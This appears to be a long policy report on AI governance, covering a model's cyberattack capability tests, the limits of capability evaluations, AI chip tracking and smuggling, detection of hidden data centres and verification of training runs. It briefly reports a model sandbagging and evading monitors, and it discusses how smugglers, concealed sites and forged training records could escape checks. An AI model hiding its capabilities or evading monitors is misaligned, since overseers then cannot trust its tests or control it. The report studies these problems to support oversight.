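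A model reaches the framework's Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's own security experts ran the tests closest to this definition. They gave Astra the source code of widely used software, standard research tools and an objective, and were not allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. It also gained higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

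Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. A rule that relied on Irregular's tests alone might have left Astra below Critical. The two results are compatible, since the targets and set-ups differed, and one well-documented success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than several failures are of what it can't.

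OpenAI limited deployment as a result. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard release refuses advanced security work, such as writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited, and that at first only a group of testers could use Astra for this. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. In OpenAI's tests, the standard configuration completed 2.4 per cent of requests for such code, while the Daybreak Blue configuration completed 92 per cent.

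OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the decisive tests and classified the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The episode is therefore good evidence that a capability trigger can work technically, but weaker evidence that one would bind an unwilling company. 80,000 Hours notes that each developer sets its own thresholds and can change them, and that OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such triggers also come late, because a model must already exist to cross a threshold, and by then someone could steal it.

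### Making the tests more dependable

Precautionary classification deals with some of the uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous until tests make that unlikely. OpenAI did this with Astra in biology, and its August measures in cybersecurity followed the same logic. A legislature could already require it. But a developer that wants to leave the restricted category must show that its model lacks an ability, and a lower bound on the model's abilities cannot show this.

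A regulator can also act when a model scores within a set margin below the threshold. On one of OpenAI's Critical biology tests, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. A margin of 15 per cent would have lowered the trigger to 0.510, and both models would have crossed it. A margin is easy to write into law but hard to size, because the regulator must estimate how much more a determined user could get out of the model. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the gain can be very large. If better software can triple a score, a safe margin below a threshold of 60 per cent would put the trigger at 20 per cent, which would probably catch a great many harmless models.

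Private test sets make it harder to train a model on the answers. The AI Futures Project recommends including some in any official measure of capability. OpenAI already uses unpublished laboratory data for its Critical biology tests, and it built a cybersecurity test from flaws that became known after Astra's training data ended. A government with money and expert time could commission such tests, but it would have to keep replacing them, and secrecy makes errors like those in FrontierMath harder for outsiders to find. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists protecting test data as an unsolved technical problem.

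Many of the remaining gaps come from limited access, which a law could expand. Apollo had three days with Astra and had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of an older model. The AI Security Institute ran short of testing time. METR had Sol's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, but its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. Evaluators with a legal right to enter, stay and publish would not need the company's approval.

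Access to the model's weights and training records would also help counter sandbagging. The AI Futures Project suggests training a model further on the tasks in question, which may bring out an ability it has been holding back. It also suggests having automated auditors search a company's research for signs that anyone trained the model to underperform. These methods differ from the monitors that Astra evaded, so OpenAI's result does not refute them.

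Other problems need new science. Reuel and colleagues consider reliable evaluation an open problem, and nobody has a general method for finding the upper limit of a model's capabilities or for converting a test score into a probability of harm. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It considers it impossible to check whether they had without deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI has that access to its own models and still doubts that it could reliably catch one that was hiding its capabilities.

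## Tracking AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Testers can examine only the models that developers show them. To learn whether anyone is training other models, a government has to know where the AI chips are. It can track new chips from the factory to the buyer and search for data centres that their owners have not reported. Tracking new chips is more promising, because only a few companies can make the parts for them.

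### From the lithography machine to the data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. These chips need high-bandwidth memory beside them to supply data fast enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into a finished chip. Manufacturers then build the chips into servers, which they sell to data centres directly or through distributors.

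An inspector could count something at every stage.

| Stage | Companies | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered, and the factories that receive them |
| Logic chips | Almost all TSMC | Wafers processed and working chips per wafer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold, and to whom |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished AI chips |
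| Servers and distribution | Many | Serial numbers and shipping records |
| Data centres | Many | Installed chips |

These counts can be checked against one another. Suppose an AI chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers report selling 8.4 million stacks to a packaging plant, enough for 1.05 million chips. If the plant reports only 1 million chips, it has to show what happened to the other 400,000 stacks.

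*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes a tracking scheme that relies on this concentration. Authorities would register each AI chip at fabrication and follow it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored site. They would normally not let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the scheme, and they would stop production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide. If tracking failed, governments could still halt all production, since there are so few plants.

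That claim is about what is physically possible. A halt would be extremely expensive, and Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan would all have to take part or give way. China's own chip factories add to the difficulty, because inspecting TSMC reveals nothing about their output. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in September 2025, mentioned reported efforts to triple China's production of AI chips in 2026.

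### How chips disappear after sale

The records are weakest after packaging, when chips pass from a few manufacturers to many resellers and buyers. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers exploit this part of the supply chain. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then vanishes. Shipments range from a few chips to as many as 10,000.

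The US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That month, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that a co-founder of Supermicro, a large American server maker, had been indicted over Nvidia chips sent to China.

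The case that drew the most attention involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Infobae reported that Megaspeed says it complies with export rules and will cooperate.

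Bloomberg journalists also found servers in a Shanghai data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The servers' manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Gigabyte's records evidently identified the first buyer, but they could not show where the servers went afterwards.

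Nobody knows how many chips take such routes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026, the company instead called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. A Financial Times investigation, which Transformer cites, had estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in three months.

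### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification checks that a chip is in the country where it is authorised to be. In the most discussed design, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, so another machine cannot answer for it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

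Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes T milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = 200 × T ÷ 2 = 100 × T kilometres

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but has almost no way to make it seem nearer. The exception is a specially built radio link, which carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a checker who suspects one should allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000.

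If a chip is in southern Malaysia, as its owner claims, a server in Singapore should receive its reply within a few milliseconds. A round trip over fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, takes at least 26 milliseconds, so the check would expose a chip that was really in Shenzhen. The method is less decisive close to a border. Guangzhou is only about 800 km from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from either China or Vietnam. The servers therefore have to be near the data centres they check.

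Transformer reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that 100 to 500 servers would be enough, at roughly $25,000 each per year. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is trivial compared with the value of the chips. The institute's researchers estimate that the necessary firmware update would cost perhaps less than $1 million. A successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, so the network might not need new machines. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

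The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could use it to sign replies from another device in Malaysia while running the real chip in China. A more ordinary problem is that a chip may stop replying because it has been smuggled, has failed, or is sitting in a warehouse. An inspector still has to visit to find out which, and by then the shell companies Grunewald describes will often have gone.

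The location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips are all where they should be. The Commerce Department addressed this in a November 2026 rule. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Enforcing such a rule requires customer records, which location data cannot replace.

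### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has a commercial tool that does part of this work. In December 2025, it introduced the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service for data-centre operators who wanted to monitor temperature, power use and faults. The company stressed that its chips contain no tracking hardware and no remote "kill switch".

The customer installs a small program on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can check the chips' identity but cannot change how they run. According to Nvidia's technical description, each chip records its own firmware and configuration and signs the record with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's servers compare the record with the expected values, daily or on request, and return a pass or a fail. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)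 adds that the tool estimates location from server readings and communication delay.

The identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot confirm cryptographically that these chips are genuine. The independent demonstration of location verification ran on H100s, so the limitation seems to come from Nvidia's product rather than the chips.

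On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They can use the tool to show American auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

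Even a much larger figure would leave the main smuggling route open, because the customer installs the software. Honest customers will readily install it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to use the tool if it helped customers get approval. A shell company can make the same promise and then break it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedure. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but that would do little to deter a buyer who planned to disappear after one shipment.

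### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group then introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips the bill covered.

Other versions were looser. A draft published by the House Rules Committee would also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026. Supporters said the bill required location verification, but ZDNet Korea noted that it does not force companies to add tracking technology or remote shut-off, and that the Commerce Secretary can waive some requirements. The text also allows a year instead of 180 days.

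In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. This is a sound objection to relying on audits alone, although the Commerce Department could address it by ordering visits at short notice.

The industry's main public objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's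 Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would not settle the matter, but the working demonstration and Nvidia's own product make the feasibility objection hard to defend. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, concluded in September that signal-based checks were also the cheapest of the permitted options. The commercial objection is stronger. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and foreign customers who distrust American monitoring may turn to suppliers such as Huawei, which would put some computing power beyond the reach of American tracking.

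By 4 December 2026, the act was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, which was the last approval the negotiators needed. They had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the act would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced chips sent abroad. If that wording survives, the department will decide how much to rely on signals and how much on auditors. Neither would stop a diverted chip from running. Foster plans a separate bill to do that by requiring processors to check for a licence before they operate.

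### Paying informants

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, relies on informants instead of signals. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that the government collects because of their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would have 120 days to open a secure channel for reports and 60 days to begin investigating a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully report violations.

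A warehouse worker or accountant may know about a diversion that chip tracking would miss, and rewards on this scale could outweigh the risk of losing a job. Because the rewards are a share of the fine, they work best against companies with money and assets within American reach. If the offender is a shell company that has already closed, there may be no fine to share. The office of Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, refers to at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, so some potential targets are large.

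### Three problems for an international agreement

An agreement to limit AI development would have to account for chips everywhere, including those that governments might want to hide, whereas export controls try to keep chips out of one country. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be monitored. They divide the task into three problems and ask whether each can still be solved as violations require less computing.

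| Problem | Success means | Typical measures | If a violation needs less computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from monitoring | No monitored site breaks the rules | Inspectors, cameras, functions on chips | Costs rise, but monitoring of each chip still works |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Every relevant new chip goes to a monitored site | Production tracking, location registers, export controls | Small thefts matter more, and secret factories may eventually become possible |
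| Detecting hidden capacity | No site above the threshold remains unknown | Satellites, electricity records, informants | Sites become hard to tell from ordinary buildings |

They then compare eight published proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, six would use satellites, and five would protect whistleblowers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues have no measure for finding hidden sites. Overall, the proposals give more attention to sites already under monitoring than to hidden ones. The comparison records only whether a proposal contains a type of measure, so a passing mention counts as much as a worked-out design. In addition, four of the eight are studies of verification methods and were not intended as complete agreements.

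Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two problems solvable today. Their argument relies on cutting the power as a last resort for monitored sites, and on the supply chain for new chips. Undeclared data centres have no such last resort, because their power cannot be cut until they are found. But if tracking new chips works, the search for these sites is mostly a one-time task at the start of the agreement, when countries declare the chips they already own and others look for any they left out.

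### How small a site can escape notice

A data centre is detectable mainly by its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what the cooling looks like for data centres of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gets rid of the heat through tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Heavy cooling equipment beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

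A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of the kind that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they can still photograph only the outside, and a hostile state can refuse them its airspace.

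The 10-megawatt figure comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single piece of open research. The result shows that data centres above 10 megawatts can be detected, but four missed sites are too few to show that smaller ones cannot be, and intelligence agencies may well do better than the classifier.

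Electricity records stop being useful at about the same size. A data centre's demand is unusual in staying nearly flat day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories show the same pattern. An earlier study estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to realistically visit. It estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, or roughly 100 H100-equivalents. At that level, investigators would also have to pick out a hidden site from millions of ordinary commercial customers. The records belong to the utility, which in many countries answers to the government suspected of hiding the site.

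All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A state could put its chips inside a large factory that already has cooling towers and a high-capacity power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable without concealment. With concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

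### How many chips are missing from the count

Ownership records are also incomplete. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, because a million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000 each. Many would also be newer than the H100 and count as more than one H100-equivalent.

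Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to identify the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. It looked only for the largest sites, and a government could demand addresses that Epoch AI had to infer. But the gap between 78 and 15 per cent suggests that an agreement would depend heavily on compulsory declarations, especially for smaller sites, which employ fewer people and produce fewer documents.

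### What a hidden site could train

A hidden site matters only if it can do something the agreement forbids. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. A site with 10,000 of them performs 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. It reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10<sup>24</sup> in about three. The same calculation for other sizes gives these times:

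| Chips | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

How much detection an agreement needs therefore depends heavily on its training threshold. Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path* would prohibit training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A violator with 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach that limit, and one with 100,000 would need more than nine months. Satellites, informants and intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of finding the larger site in that time. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their limit at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which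 a site at the edge of satellite detection could exceed in a month.

A high threshold makes the search easier, but this advantage shrinks as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP now will take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years. If it falls sixfold each year, that will happen in less than four. Inspectors would then have to find sites a thousand times smaller to prevent the same capability.

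### MIRI's plan to gather the chips in monitored sites

The strictest of the eight proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the prohibition would begin at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

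The limit is low even compared with the computation used to train models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make models at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

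At this limit, a hidden site with 1,000 chips, far too small for satellites to detect reliably, could complete a forbidden run in 29 days. Even 100 chips in a shipping container could do it in under ten months. Outside observation cannot enforce the prohibition, so the draft is designed to leave as few chips as possible outside monitored buildings.

Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would first locate existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. The coalition would then gather the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. It would also track new chips from the factory to these facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together anywhere else.

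The number 16 makes sense given the table, because a cluster of that size needs about five years to reach the prohibited level, though only 18 days to reach the level at which monitoring begins. The rule also makes a violation much easier to prove. If inspectors find 500 chips in an unregistered warehouse, they do not have to work out what the chips have been computing, because keeping them there is already a breach.

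Of the eight proposals, only MIRI's draft includes this consolidation, and Koopmanschap and Barten base their own scheme on it. Consolidation would place heavy demands on ordinary users. A university laboratory with three standard eight-chip servers would have to move them to a monitored facility or give one up. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing some benefits of AI, risking the exposure of sensitive information and burdening industry. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

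Koopmanschap and Barten believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. That depends mostly on the first step, accounting for the chips that already exist. A country that concealed 1,000 chips when it joined would be hiding about one in 20,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's count, and even perfect tracking of new production would never reveal them. The country could also split them among 63 sites, each small enough to be legal, and train a model across the sites over the internet. Slow connections between sites have made this inefficient, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that training methods that need less communication will make enforcement harder. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's searches, and what either would do after finding a hidden site.

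## Checking what declared chips are used for

If a country declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, inspectors can confirm the number by counting them, but they still will not know whether the chips are doing permitted work or training a forbidden model. They have to find that out without seeing the owner's code, training data or model weights, because a rival government could use these to catch up.

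*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, splits the task in two. Inspectors have to establish that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules. They also have to establish that the chips could not have done much undeclared work. Most of the available techniques help with only one of these.

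### Snapshots of a model in training

Much of the later work builds on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and each chip updates its own part after every training step. At any moment, a chip in a training run therefore holds a piece of the model as it stands at that point. Shavit's scheme uses these pieces as evidence:

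1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software freezes it briefly and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce, and keeps it where the owner cannot change it.
2. For every training run, the owner saves a transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model at intervals.
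3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must supply the transcript of the run that produced the snapshot. Inspectors re-run parts of it to see whether the training it describes leads to the recorded weights.
5. If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much compute the run used, what data went into it and how the model performs on agreed tests. An owner who cannot supply a matching transcript comes under suspicion for that reason alone.

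The re-running happens in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connections. The owner first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, where a program confirms that they match the hashes, runs the tests and reports the result. The inspectors learn whether the run complied without ever seeing the data or the weights.

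Shavit acknowledges that the scheme has large gaps. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs, and a state with unlimited physical access can probably defeat those features where they exist. Inspectors therefore also look for damage. He also knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other scientific computing. Until someone finds one, owners will have to exempt some of their chips, and inspectors can verify only how the rest are used.

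### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose the forbidden run used a share p of the chips. A randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − p, and s such choices all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>s</sup>. The chance of catching at least one chip from the run is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>s</sup>

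If a training run used 1 per cent of the chips and inspectors sample 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one chip from the run is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. The number of chips they must sample to keep that chance rises quickly as the share used in the run falls.

| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Chance of success with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
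|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

This result holds only if the owner cannot predict or influence the choice of chips. The register must also be complete, since inspectors will never select a chip that is not on it. Finally, every chip that took part must carry evidence, and the inspectors must recognise it.

Shavit's formula allows for chips that carry no evidence. If a chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, its chance of holding at least one after 30 days is 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95 per cent. Three hundred inspections then have a 94 per cent chance of catching a run on 1 per cent of the chips, compared with 95 per cent if every chip in the run held a snapshot. With one snapshot every 100 days, the chance would drop to 54 per cent. More frequent snapshots would help the inspectors but slow training,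 because the other chips in a run may have to wait while one pauses to take a snapshot.

A lower training limit requires more inspections. Shavit calculates how many a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, the number is 60 if the limit is about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 771 if it is about 10<sup>25</sup>, and 24,300 if it is about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The 90 per cent chance applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because snapshots from before a run passes the limit cannot show a violation.

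Shavit estimates that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year to enforce a limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If each inspector can check 1,000 a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. MIRI's draft treaty sets a lower limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier chips. Using those figures and treating each chip as one H100, Shavit's formula gives about 1.5 million inspections a year, which would require a large but not impossible agency of about 1,500 inspectors.

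### Proving that a training record is genuine

All of this relies on inspectors being able to recognise a false transcript. They could re-run the whole of training, but that would cost as much as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a cheaper check, which lets a developer prove that it trained a particular model, for instance in a dispute over ownership. The checker picks a recorded checkpoint, W<sub>i</sub>, and trains the model from there for k steps on the recorded data. The checker then compares the result, W′<sub>i+k</sub>, with the next recorded checkpoint and accepts the segment if the two are close enough:

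‖W<sub>i+k</sub> − W′<sub>i+k</sub>‖ < ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because small variations in the hardware make even honest repetitions drift apart.

If a transcript has 1,000 segments and inspectors re-run 20 of them, they use 2 per cent of the original compute and will almost certainly expose a record that is false throughout. But if the developer has joined two different runs together, only the segment at the join is false, and the inspectors have a 2 per cent chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights.

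Researchers have since found several ways to forge these records. A developer hiding a forbidden training run is also better able to forge them than a forger in an ownership dispute, because it knows the model's true history and may be willing to use as much computing power on the false record as it used for training. Shavit left finding a provably secure method to future research.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes methods that leave a developer fewer ways to fake a training record. It defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker of what data produced a set of weights. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random number that determines the chance elements of training, so it cannot choose a convenient one afterwards. Another uses the fact that models temporarily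 remember recent training data unusually well. If a model has just trained on the examples listed in the training transcript, the checkpoint from that moment should perform better than usual on them. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning.

Baker and colleagues consider these tests limited because a forger may invent a method nobody has tried. One of the strongest defences, randomising the order of the training data in advance, also does not work when a model generates its own training data as it goes. Much of the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models works that way, so the defence is weakest for a kind of training that has become more important since 2023.

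The running costs come from storage and re-computation. One checkpoint can take up terabytes, and the owner has to keep the checkpoints until the inspectors finish. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 per cent overhead far more readily than a 20 per cent overhead.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

Even a genuine transcript does not show that the chips did nothing else. To find out, Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which resembles a financial audit. Inspectors measure how long the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server, and work out how much of that time the declared work explains:

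chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

If a data centre's 10,000 H100s were active for 90 days, they ran for 21.6 million chip-hours. Its owner declares one training run of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour at peak speed, but chips reach only a share of that speed, called their utilisation. Whether the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours therefore depends on the utilisation that inspectors assume.

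| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 21.6 million | Almost none |
| 40% | 17.4 million | 4.2 million |
| 50% | 13.9 million | 7.7 million |

If the chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation, the remaining time would be enough for another 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, six times MIRI's limit, but at 32 per cent the declared work would account for all of their time. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Inspectors who want to be safe will assume high utilisation, which will make an honest developer with inefficient software look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

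They conclude that measurements from outside the chip suit rules that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. The larger the data centre, the smaller the share of its computing that can go undeclared. In this example, a forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP every 90 days would take 3.2 per cent of the chips' time, or 0.32 per cent in a data centre ten times larger.

### Recognising training by its use of power

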